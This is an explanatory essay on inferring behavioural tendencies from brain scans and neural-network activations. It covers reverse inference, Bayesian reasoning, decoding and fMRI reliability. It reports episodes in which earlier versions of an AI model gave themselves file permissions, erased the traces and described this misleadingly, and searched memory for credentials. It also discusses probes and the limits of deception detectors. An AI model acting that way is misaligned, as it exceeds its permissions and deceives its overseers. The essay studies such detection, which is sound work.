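# Inferring behavioural dispositions from internal measurements of people and AI systems

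## What does it mean to infer a disposition from an internal measurement?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way when certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. Examples are the fragility of glass and a person's short temper. We mostly learn about dispositions by watching behaviour. Neuroscientists and AI researchers sometimes start instead from an internal measurement, hoping to learn about behaviour that nobody has yet seen. An internal measurement is a measurement of what is inside a system, such as the structure or activity of a brain or the numbers inside a neural network.

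In 2009 an Illinois jury had to choose between execution and life imprisonment for Brian Dugan, who had pleaded guilty to the rape and murder of a ten-year-old girl in 1983. The defence called Kent Kiehl, a neuroscientist who studies the brains of high-security prisoners. According to Stanford Law School's *Neuroscience and Sentencing* (2009), Kiehl testified that brain scans and a diagnostic checklist showed abnormal functioning like that found in other psychopaths. The court also saw a diagram of Dugan's brain with X's marking areas of unusually low grey-matter density. Pacific Standard's *A Mind of Crime* described the question before the jurors as whether his brain had left him "spring-loaded for violence". The defence offered this evidence in mitigation, arguing that a man who struggles to control himself is less culpable. That argument depends on a claim about how Dugan tends to act,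 and someone could have used the same claim to argue that he was dangerous.

The AI case comes from Anthropic's 2026 safety report on its language model Claude Mythos Preview, which describes rare episodes in which earlier versions of the model broke a rule and then hid the fact. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts one episode in which the model injected code to give itself permission to edit a file, removed the traces, and described the removal in a comment as innocent tidying. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes at one of its layers while processing an input. They found patterns that they associate with concealment and strategic manipulation, and concluded that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where the model's written text left this unclear.

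### What a disposition is

On the simplest philosophical account, an object is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. Everyday words for dispositions specify neither M nor C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of fragility, which could mean a tendency to shatter, crack or collapse when struck, twisted or shaken. "Dangerous" and "deceptive" have the same gaps. "Dangerous", for example, leaves open who is at risk, after what provocation, and over how many years. Until these details are specified, no measurement could confirm or refute a claim that uses such a word.

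An object can have a disposition that it never shows. If a fragile glass is wrapped well in packing material, it will not break when someone strikes the parcel. Most people would still call the glass fragile, because the packing protects it without changing the glass itself. Philosophers call the packing a masker. A mimicker, by contrast, produces the behaviour in an object that lacks the disposition. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a nearby Hater of Styrofoam who tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile.

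Lewis also proposed a repair to the simple account. On his version, an object is disposed to do M when C occurs if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. The molecular structure of the glass is one such property. A researcher who scans a brain or reads a network's activations to learn about behaviour is in effect looking for B.

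Philosophers disagree about whether B is enough. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not disposed to break when struck. If they are right, two glasses with identical insides can differ in what they are disposed to do, and inspecting the insides could not reveal the difference. In practice, one can include the surroundings in the condition. Both sides can accept a claim such as "violent when drunk and provoked, outside prison", and evidence can support or undermine it.

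### States, single acts and the dispute over traits

Dispositions differ from passing states. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* uses a definition from earlier work, in which a personality state has the same content as the corresponding trait but lasts for less time. Someone with an anxious disposition becomes anxious often and with little cause, but even a calm person may be anxious for ten minutes before an exam. A single act is even weaker evidence of a disposition than a passing state, since a person who lies once may otherwise be honest all their life.

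*How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* summarises latent state–trait theory, which splits an observed score into a true momentary state and measurement error, and then treats the stable trait as one component of the momentary state. Only repeated measurement can separate these parts. Anthropic's readings of the cover-ups measure states, because they concern what was active in the network during particular episodes. Inferring the model's standing tendencies from them needs further argument.

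Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people have broad, stable tendencies. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that correlated trait questionnaires with behaviour, or behaviour in one situation with behaviour in another. He reported that the correlations rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. He took this as evidence against the idea that traits are broad dispositions.

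Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been correlating the wrong things. Any single act reflects the mood, the company and the accidents of the day, and these influences tend to cancel when one averages over many occasions. A standard formula in test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the size of the effect. If single acts correlate with one another at *r*, then averages over *k* acts correlate at

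*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 20 the result is 0.83. Data from daily life fit the pattern. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average levels of trait-related experiences in one week correlated at 0.93 or above with their averages in the next. Yet stable differences between people accounted for only 31 to 55 per cent of the variation in daily behaviours, depending on the trait, and the rest was variation within the same person.

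Epstein's reply supports predicting average behaviour much more than predicting a single act. On the same assumptions, an average over twenty past acts correlates with the next single act at only 0.41, and even an endless record would raise that to no more than the square root of 0.2, about 0.45. A scan that measured a disposition perfectly would have the same limit when used to forecast a single act.

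In a 1979 reply, *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reports, Mischel accepted that behaviour is substantially stable over time but maintained that it is not very consistent across situations. For example, someone may argue at every Monday meeting but not at home. On the other side of the debate, David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted famous results about the power of situations into correlations and got figures of roughly 0.4, so situations alone had predicted behaviour no better than traits had.

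Later theories mostly stop setting traits against situations. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* describes two of the most influential. Whole trait theory treats a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states, with a typical level and a spread. The cognitive-affective processing system, which Mischel developed with Yuichi Shoda, treats personality as a network that turns situations into responses, so a person who defers to superiors and bullies subordinates is behaving quite consistently. This second theory fits the conditional definition of a disposition very well, but it doesn't provide a one-word label that applies everywhere, which is usually what courts and AI developers want.

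### What the instruments record

Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a picture of the brain's anatomy, from which researchers calculate the volume, thickness or density of tissue in different regions. The X's on Dugan's diagram marked measurements of this kind. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygenation over seconds while a person rests or performs a task. These changes accompany nerve cell activity, so fMRI relates more closely to thought and behaviour than an anatomical picture does, according to Live Science's *How Brain Scans Are Used In Murder Trials*, but it still measures that activity indirectly. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the voltages that large groups of nerve cells produce when they are active together. It can time this activity to the millisecond but is poor at locating its source.

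A language model has a rough counterpart to the split between anatomy and activity. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model, while its activations change with every input. Engineers can record every weight and activation exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do for a brain, but they cannot look up what those numbers mean. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that networks spread one concept over many neurons and that a single neuron can help represent several concepts.

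### Three steps from reading to conduct

An inference from an internal measurement to a prediction about behaviour has three steps:

1. From the reading to an internal property. The instrument delivers numbers, and the researcher concludes that something is true of the inside of the system: this brain responds weakly to other people's distress, or this network is representing concealment.
2. From the internal property to a disposition. The researcher concludes that a system with this property tends to do M when C.
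3. From the disposition to conduct in a new situation. The researcher concludes that the system will do M here, in circumstances where nobody has observed it.

Any of the three steps can fail even if the other two hold. If each step independently has a 0.8 probability of holding, all three hold about half the time.

An internal measurement can be accurate even when the property inferred from it is wrong. Neuroimagers call this step from observed activity to the mental process behind it "reverse inference". During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran an automated search for transcripts in which certain features (patterns of activation that researchers have matched to a concept) were unusually active. In some of these transcripts, the model was only reading text about the concept or writing fiction in which a character brought it up, and the researchers had to remove these cases before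 looking for misconduct. Probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, carry a further risk. Davies and Khakzar explain that a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise the right answers, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network.

The step from property to disposition is easier to overlook. In one session, an earlier version of Mythos Preview needed credentials it did not have and searched for them in the memory of a running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Anthropic tested the feature's effect on behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a network's activations. Strong amplification of the feature suppressed the search, and the model refused to continue on the grounds that the task was unsafe. Subtracting the feature also suppressed the search,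 but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more frequent, but refusals became dominant at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature encodes both the content of the risky act and a negative connotation. Whether or not that explanation is correct, someone could be right that the network represents its action as unsafe and still be wrong about whether strengthening the feature makes misconduct more or less likely.

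Even where the measured property accompanies misbehaviour, it may belong to a narrower disposition than the label suggests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model has a disposition, but it is probably a learned reflex rather than strategic deception, which the paper defines as acting *in order to* create false beliefs. The paper compares the model with a dog that whines at the door and, once outside, only wants to play. The dog may mean to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. To find out, one would have to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Calling a model strategically deceptive therefore involves claims about its behaviour in other scenarios, and a measurement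 taken in one scenario does not establish those claims.

In its account of the cover-ups, Anthropic took the activations as evidence that the model represented its actions as deceptive, but did not conclude that the model was pursuing a hidden aim. It was "fairly confident" that the incidents were attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means.

Finally, one can be right about a disposition and still predict conduct wrongly, because conduct also depends on circumstances. A fragile glass may survive a fall if it is well packed, daring and cautious drivers both stop at a red light, and a man who attacks people when drunk may live peacefully for twenty years in a prison without alcohol. It is more worrying when harmful behaviour appears after tests have found no sign of it. Before Anthropic allowed its staff to use Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company, it set aside 24 hours for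 testing and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, partly because the testers had not put enough pressure on the model in the very long working sessions that worried them most. Most of those tests looked at behaviour, but a probe that researchers check only in short test conversations may also fail to generalise to long sessions.

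### Reliability, validity and error rates

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same individual agree. If researchers scan twenty people twice, a month apart, and the people with the thickest cortex in the first scan also have the thickest in the second, the measurement is reliable. For a language model, repeating the same input gives practically identical activations, so the useful check is whether differently worded inputs lead to the same conclusion about the model.

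Validity is how well a measurement captures what its users claim it does and supports the use they make of it. Reliable measurements often lack validity. For example, a tape measure gives nearly the same head circumference every week, but is worthless as a test of honesty. An unreliable measurement can hardly be valid, because noise weakens its correlations with other measures. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a brain measure with a reliability of 0.5 and a behavioural measure with a reliability of 0.8 have a true correlation of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.32.

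A measurement that sorts cases into two groups can miss true cases or wrongly flag others. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it clears. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 released prisoners will commit a violent offence, and that a test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. The test will flag 80 of those 100 people and 90 of the other 900, so fewer than half of the people it flags will commit a violent offence.

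That last figure depends on the base rate, which is how common a process, trait or outcome is in the population. If only 10 of the 1,000 were future offenders, the same test would flag 8 of them and 99 other people, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

Researchers often report a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), that does not depend on where they set the threshold for flagging a case. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two liars score 9 and 5 on some scale and three honest people score 6, 3 and 2, the liar scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a liar and an honest person, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

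The AUROC does not take the base rate into account, which is a serious omission when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic put the rate of cover-ups like the ones described above at fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. A detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99 per cent would have an AUROC of at least 0.98. Among ten million interactions there would be at most 100 cover-ups, and the detector would catch about 99 per cent of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so someone who read a thousand flagged transcripts could expect to find about one cover-up at most.

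## How much does activity in a brain region say about what the mind is doing?

In most brain-imaging experiments, researchers reason from mind to brain. They give people in a scanner a task that should engage some mental process, such as reading, and record which regions become more active than during a comparison task. They then conclude that region Z is active when people do X. The first step in inferring a disposition from a functional scan is reverse inference, which goes the other way, from activity in Z to the conclusion that the person was doing X.

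In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of fMRI papers that infer mental processes from brain activity. He wrote that nearly every paper, including his own, used such inferences to explain activity that nobody had predicted. In some studies the main conclusion depended on them. One team scanned people punishing partners who had cheated them in an economic game and saw activity in the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Earlier studies had linked this structure to reward, so the team inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in rats' striatum when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

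As deductive logic, this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if reward always activates the striatum, activity in the striatum does not imply reward unless nothing else activates it. Few regions are that specialised. For example, pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that learning, surprise and attention activate it too.

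Poldrack wanted to know how much support a given activation provides for a reverse inference. He did not conclude that such inferences are worthless. Scientists often reason from an effect to its most probable cause, and a conclusion can be well supported even if it does not follow deductively.

### The inference in probabilities

Bayes' rule answers that question. Let X be the event that a mental process is engaged and Z the event that a region is active. Then

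P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability that the process is engaged given that the region is active. P(X) is the prior, or base rate, which is the probability that the process is engaged given the task, before anyone looks at the scan. The other two quantities are the probability of activity when the process is engaged and when it is not.

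The rule is easier to use with odds, where a probability of *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*):

posterior odds = prior odds × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The ratio on the right, called the Bayes factor, measures the region's selectivity, or how much more often it is active when this process is occurring than when it isn't. Suppose a region is active 90 per cent of the time when people feel disgust and 80 per cent of the time when they don't. The Bayes factor is then only 1.125, so activity in the region is almost no evidence of disgust. Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

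### Broca's area and language

Poldrack tried the calculation on what should be a favourable case, inferring language processing from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. An earlier study had found a point in Broca's area that was active during language tasks. He centred a cube 20 mm wide on that point and counted how often language comparisons and other comparisons reported activity inside it.

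| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Cube active | 166 | 199 |
| Cube not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons, so P(Z | X) is 0.191. It was active in 199 of the 2,353 others, so P(Z | not X) is 0.085. Dividing one by the other gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If language was as likely as not to begin with, the posterior is

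0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

On Jeffreys's convention this is weak evidence, even though few regions have a closer historical association with a mental function.

The figure of 0.69 also depends on the even prior. *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (Pessoa, 2014) cites 0.69 as the probability of language given activation in Broca's area, without mentioning the prior. Other priors give quite different answers. If language has only a 10 per cent chance of being engaged, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are about 1 to 4, and the posterior is 0.20. In the database itself, 27 per cent of the comparisons concerned language. With that as the prior, the posterior is 166 out of 365, or 0.45, so activity in the cube came more often from studies of something other than language.

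In reverse inference, the prior probability that a process is engaged is usually low because, as Poldrack notes, researchers generally use the method for processes that the task did not directly manipulate. When a task does manipulate a process directly, researchers don't need a scan to know that the process is engaged.

The same counts show that one can conclude little from a lack of activity. About 81 per cent of the language comparisons reported no activity in the cube, and finding it inactive lowers a prior probability of 0.5 for language processing only to 0.47.

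These numbers are rough because BrainMap sorts experiments into coarse categories such as language, memory and attention. An experiment filed under another heading may also involve language, for instance if participants silently name the pictures they see. That would make the region look less selective than it is. Poldrack argued that reverse inference would not become powerful until researchers agreed on a detailed list of mental processes, which he called a cognitive ontology.

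### Region size and prior evidence

Activity in a large region is weaker evidence of what the mind is doing, because the region is likely to contain patches of tissue that do different things, and activity in any of them counts as activity in the region. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of different widths around the same point. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a 4 mm cube, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. The table shows the resulting posteriors for three of the cubes.

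| Prior probability of language | 4 mm cube | 20 mm cube | 40 mm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has a volume of about 20,000 cubic millimetres, equal to a cube 27 mm wide. Reported activity "in Broca's area" may therefore be weaker evidence than activity in the 20 mm cube. Smaller regions give stronger evidence, but fewer studies report activity in them, so the estimate of selectivity is based on fewer cases.

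The other way to strengthen the inference is to raise the prior with evidence from outside the scanner. Poldrack's example is a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. Some dilemmas were "personal", such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. From the active regions, Greene's team inferred that these dilemmas engaged emotion more than impersonal ones did. People also took longer to call the act appropriate than inappropriate in personal dilemmas, while the the pattern was reversed in impersonal ones. The team read the delay as a sign of emotional conflict, and Poldrack thought that the scans and response times together made a better case than the scans alone, provided that one accepts this reading. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a later critique, objects that the regions in question take part in many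 processes, so the scans are a very weak test of the theory. Both could be right, in which case most of the support for the theory comes from the response times.

### Envy, disgust and the busiest parts of the brain

Five years later, Poldrack returned to the problem in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* (2011), giving examples of informal reverse inference. In this kind of inference, researchers interpret an activation by recalling what other studies found in the same place, without estimating any probabilities. One example was *When your gain is my pain and your pain is my gain* (2009), a study of envy and schadenfreude. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, nineteen volunteers read about a protagonist, with whom they were to identify, and three other students, one of whom outdid the protagonist in ways that mattered to them. This student provoked more envy and more activity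 in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. When the envied student suffered a misfortune, the volunteers' pleasure was associated with activity in the ventral striatum.

So far, the reasoning has gone from a feeling the volunteers reported to a brain region. The claim that envy is a kind of pain and schadenfreude a kind of reward goes further. To the extent that it rests on the scans, it depends on treating activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign of pain and activity in the striatum as a sign of reward. The anterior cingulate is a particularly poor sign of pain. When Poldrack mapped how often each part of the brain was active across 3,489 studies of all kinds, it was among the most frequently active regions, some of which were active in more than a fifth of the studies.

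Journalists and marketers have used the same reasoning with less caution. In a talk, Poldrack quoted a 2007 newspaper article about brain scans of American voters looking at pictures of presidential candidates. According to the article, activity in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, showed that voters with a low opinion of John Edwards felt disgust at his picture. But researchers have also found the front part of the insula active during pain, attention to one's own heartbeat and other bodily sensations, error monitoring, sustained attention, speech processing, empathy and working memory.

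### From single regions to whole-brain patterns

Poldrack's calculation for Broca's area relied on a database, and a larger one allows the same calculation for every point in the brain. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, a program that extracts the coordinates of reported activations from published papers and records which words the papers use. By 2015, it covered more than 10,000 studies and 360,000 activations (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2015, *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*). A user can look up which regions papers about pain report as active, and also how likely a paper is to be about pain if it reports activity at a certain point.

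The mental processes that activate a brain region can be very different from the ones its activity best predicts. Luke Chang and colleagues used Neurosynth to study the insula and found that nearly every kind of task activates its front part, but that this activity best predicted switching between tasks and holding back a response. Poldrack and Yarkoni suggest that the region may contribute to some basic part of goal-directed thought that most tasks require, which would explain why so many of them activate it.

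Automation reduces quality. Neurosynth cannot reliably tell whether a reported activation was an increase or a decrease in blood flow, and its probabilities describe the words in a paper, which are only a rough guide to what went on in the participants' minds. Researchers also disagree about what its results show. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used it to argue that the upper part of the anterior cingulate is selective for pain. In *Still not selective*, Tal Yarkoni defended his earlier verdict that nothing about Neurosynth supported any of their major conclusions.

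A further improvement is to use the pattern of activity across many places in the brain at once, which researchers call decoding. They divide each scan into thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and label the scan with what the person was doing at the time. They then train a classifier, a program that gives each voxel a positive or negative weight, adds up the weighted activity, and uses the total to assign the scan to a category. Finally, they test the classifier on scans not used in training, often from different people.

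Classifiers give much better results than any single region does. In work that Poldrack and Yarkoni review, one classifier identified which of eight tasks a new person was performing with more than 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Another distinguished 26 task comparisons with more than 50 per cent accuracy, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. Others identified which of 120 photographs a person was looking at. CEA's *Functional MRI and Neurocognitive Mapping* describes neural networks that were trained on tens of thousands of images from many laboratories and decoded more than 50 classes of mental process without information about how the experiments had been designed.

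Some decoders are designed to detect experiences and intentions. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf describes several in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*. One study showed people two overlapping sets of stripes and decoded, with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, which set they were attending to. Another distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93 per cent sensitivity and specificity. A third predicted whether people would choose to add or subtract two numbers, using brain activity from four seconds before they were aware of deciding. Its accuracy was 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

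The pain result is impressive in Bayesian terms. Its Bayes factor is 0.93 / 0.07, or about 13, which would raise a prior of 0.10 to 0.60, whereas activity in the Broca's area cube would raise the same prior to 0.20. But a Bayes factor compares specific alternatives, here pain and warmth. It could be far lower if pain were compared with something else, such as nausea or fright.

Poldrack and Yarkoni make the same point about decoding in general. High accuracies partly reflect how few options the classifier has to choose from, and in 2015 they thought that decoding mental states without such limits was closer to fiction than to science. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* adds that most studies had achieved their accuracy by restricting themselves to a single context, and that there was little evidence that their classifiers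 would work at new research sites, with new experimental designs or in new populations. The 50-class result partly addresses this concern because its images came from a mixture of sources, but the people scanned were still all doing laboratory tasks.

### Defences of reverse inference

Other researchers have tried to defend a narrower form of reverse inference. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, restricts the inference to a known task, because knowing what the person is doing makes many of the processes that can activate a region irrelevant. Suppose a region responds to sounding out words, listening to music and planning hand movements. Across all experiments, its activity is ambiguous. But if the person is lying still and reading in silence, we can set aside music and hand movements, and activity may be good evidence that they are sounding out the words. Every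 probability in the formula is now conditional on the task, and the region can be selective within the task even if it is not selective in general.

Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis and noted that he and Anthony Wagner had made a similar point in 2004. But he objected that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way. They mostly use it in unfamiliar tasks, where they don't know what to expect and have no earlier data from the same task. This is a good objection to common practice, but it applies less to a test designed in advance. Hutzler's conditions hold if every subject performs the same task and researchers have already measured how often the region is active in that task with and without the process. These conditions no longer hold when someone applies the result to behaviour outside the task.

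The philosopher Edouard Machery drops the prior. On his account, we can infer from a scan which of two hypotheses the evidence favours, but not how probable it is that a process was engaged. The evidence favours process A over process B if the activation is more probable when A is engaged than when B is. The region has to discriminate between A and B, but it does not have to be selective for A among all possible processes. This suits a scientist who wants evidence to choose between two theories of how people perform a task.

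Comparing how well two hypotheses explain the activity is less useful to someone who has to act on the answer. Evidence can favour a hypothesis that remains improbable. In the Broca's area example, the activity is more than twice as likely if language was engaged than if it wasn't, but with a prior of 0.10, the chance that language was engaged is still only one in five. The result also depends on which hypotheses are compared. Amygdala activity might favour fear over boredom but not help distinguish fear from surprise, so a court that heard only about fear and boredom would get a misleading impression of the evidence.

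Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, proposes a way to test psychological theories without identifying any process from its location. Suppose that according to one theory, two tasks involve the same processes, but according to another, one of the tasks involves an additional process. Qualitatively different patterns of brain activity in the two tasks would support the second theory, whichever regions are involved. The method assumes only that the same process does not move from one region to another between conditions of the same experiment.

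Henson's minimum requirement for a "qualitative" difference is a statistical interaction, meaning that the difference in activity between the two tasks is itself different in two regions. One region passing the threshold for significance while another narrowly misses it is not enough. Both regions must also change in the same direction from a common baseline in at least one of the tasks. Without this check, a single process that excites one region and suppresses the other could look like two processes. A stricter version also requires one region to respond more to the first task and the other more to the second, because blood flow may follow nerve activity differently in different parts of the brain.

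Henson illustrates the method with memory. When people recognise a word from a list, they sometimes remember the moment they saw it and sometimes just know it is familiar. Some psychologists think these are two kinds of memory, while others think they are stronger and weaker degrees of one kind. Henson's team found that a region at the back of the brain, the posterior cingulate, was more active for "remember" answers, while a region in the right frontal lobe was more active for "know" answers. This seemed to support the view that there are two kinds of memory.

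The team then wondered whether the frontal region was involved in double-checking uncertain answers. In a new experiment, people rated their confidence that each word was old or new. The frontal region was most active when confidence was low, whether the person called the word old or new, so a theory with one kind of memory plus a checking process could also explain the data. Henson concludes that forward inferences are only as good as the theories they compare. They also concern how people in general perform a task, and are not meant to show what one person was thinking.

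### Successful decoding without an explanation

Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan have argued that decoding solves the problem of reverse inference, because a classifier learns from the same experiment which patterns of activity go with which mental process and needs no assumptions about what each region does. Weiskopf disagrees, and distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference that people may want to make. A predictive inference requires that brain activity be a reliable sign of a mental process. A functional inference also requires that the activity carry out the process. Doctors use the blood level of a certain form of haemoglobin as a sign of diabetes without supposing that it causes the disease, and brain activity can be a sign in the same way. Weiskopf gives the example of a neural signature of deception, which could be highly predictive, and useful in court, without tracking how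 the brain implements an intention to deceive.

Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* gives several reasons why successful decoding does not establish function. Classifiers use any information that helps, including by-products of the task. If people press different buttons in two tasks, activity in the motor cortex can distinguish the tasks, even though the researchers are interested in something else. The paper also mentions a study that decoded the processing of rewards and punishments from 30 per cent of all voxels, spread over almost every major division of the brain. It is hard to believe that so much of the brain has that function.

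A classifier's weights can also mislead. If region A carries a signal *s* mixed with noise *n*, and region B carries only half of the same noise, the best classifier computes A − 2B, which cancels the noise and leaves *s*. Region B then has twice the weight of region A, so a map of the weights would show it as more important, even though it contains no information about the process. Such maps can also be unstable. In one study that Weiskopf cites, the most accurate version of a classifier was the least informative about which regions mattered, because its weight maps were the least consistent between runs. As researchers varied a setting of the classifier, its accuracy fell from about 72 to 50 per cent, while the correlation between weight maps from repeated runs rose from 0 to 0.5.

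Classifiers trained on patterns of brain activity can also face the old ambiguity, because one region may have several functions. André Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether people were moving their eyes left or right, using activity in part of the parietal lobe, and it was correct about 70 per cent of the time. They then applied it unchanged to people doing mental arithmetic, treating "right" as addition and "left" as subtraction. It was correct about 55 per cent of the time, with 61 per cent for addition and 49 per cent for subtraction. The researchers concluded that the region contributes to both eye movements and arithmetic. A given pattern there could therefore mean that someone is looking to the right, adding, or doing something more abstract that both involve.

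Researchers disagree over how far this scepticism should go. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) agree that decoding models are not generally models of how the brain processes information. Weiskopf quotes them as making an exception for a decoder that predicts people's behavioural responses, which they think can be interpreted as an abstract model of the computations behind those responses. He rejects this exception because a classifier finds associations and has no built-in way to tell causes from effects or side effects. Distinguishing these takes other evidence, such as the effects of brain damage or stimulation.

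A pattern of brain activity that reliably accompanies an intention to deceive can be used to predict deception whether or not it implements the intention, as long as the two continue to occur together. A decoder that depends on button presses will fail when people answer aloud, and its accuracy in the original experiment would not reveal this. Knowing the pattern's function therefore helps forecasters judge whether the decoder would still work when circumstances change.

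### From a present process to a lasting trait

Even a perfect decoder would identify only a passing state. If it showed that a man felt a surge of anger when he saw a photograph of a stranger, we still would not know whether he is prone to anger.

Bayes' rule applies to this step too. Suppose that 5 per cent of people have an unusually angry disposition, and that the photograph angers 90 per cent of them and 60 per cent of everyone else. Knowing for certain that the man felt angry raises the probability that he has the disposition from 5 to about 7 per cent. If the photograph angered only 10 per cent of other people, the probability would rise to about 32 per cent. These results depend on how often the photograph angers people with and without the disposition, not on how well the scanner detects anger.

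Neither BrainMap nor Neurosynth can supply those figures. Their entries are mostly averages over groups of participants, so they show which tasks activate a region in people generally. If a task makes nearly everyone angry, activity that indicates anger is poor evidence of how one person differs from others. Researchers can identify a mental process more accurately by restricting the inference to a known task, comparing rival hypotheses or decoding whole-brain patterns, but none of these methods provides data on how individuals differ. To get that data, researchers have to scan many people under the same conditions, check that the results are reliable, and compare them with how those people behave elsewhere.

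## How reliably do brain measures track differences in behaviour between people?

A task can activate a brain region in nearly everyone and still be little use for telling people apart. Suppose that pictures of frightened faces raise activity in some region by 1 unit on average. People's true responses differ slightly, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.1, and each scan adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Almost every scan will then show an increase, and the task will look like a success. But its reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, which is only

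0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2

If researchers scan the same people twice, a month apart, the two sets of scores will correlate at about 0.2, so a person's rank in the first scan will poorly predict their rank in the second.

Experimenters who want to know what a typical brain does have good reason to choose tasks like this, to which everybody responds alike, because differences between people are a nuisance to them. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, describe how neuroscientists developed tasks for this purpose and then reused them to study how people differ. For example, threatening pictures activate the amygdala, so researchers reasoned that people with a stronger amygdala response should be more sensitive to threat, and perhaps more prone to anxiety. This reasoning also assumes that the same people respond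 strongly each time.

### Scanning the same people twice

Elliott's team tested this premise by pooling 56 articles in which researchers had scanned people at least twice while they did the same task. The articles covered 66 tasks and just over 1,000 participants. Researchers usually measure agreement between scans with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which estimates the share of variance that comes from differences between people. By convention, a value below 0.4 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent. The recommended minimums are 0.8 for clinical use and 0.9 for interpreting one person's score.

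In studies that reported every reliability coefficient they had calculated for task fMRI, the average was 0.397. In studies that reported only coefficients that were statistically significant or above some minimum, the average was 0.705, so someone who read only those studies would have thought task fMRI quite reliable. Measurements of deep brain regions, including the amygdala and striatum, were less reliable than those of the cortex.

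Old scanners or outdated methods might explain the low average, so Elliott and colleagues also analysed recent scans from two large projects. The Human Connectome Project had scanned 45 young American adults twice, about 140 days apart. The Dunedin Study, which follows people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, had rescanned 20 of its members after about 79 days. The two projects used eleven widely used tasks in total, and every task strongly activated its target region in the group as a whole. The table gives the average reliabilities.

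| Measure | Human Connectome Project | Dunedin Study |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the region the task targets | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Activity in other regions | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Thickness of regions of the cortex | 0.89 | 0.85 |
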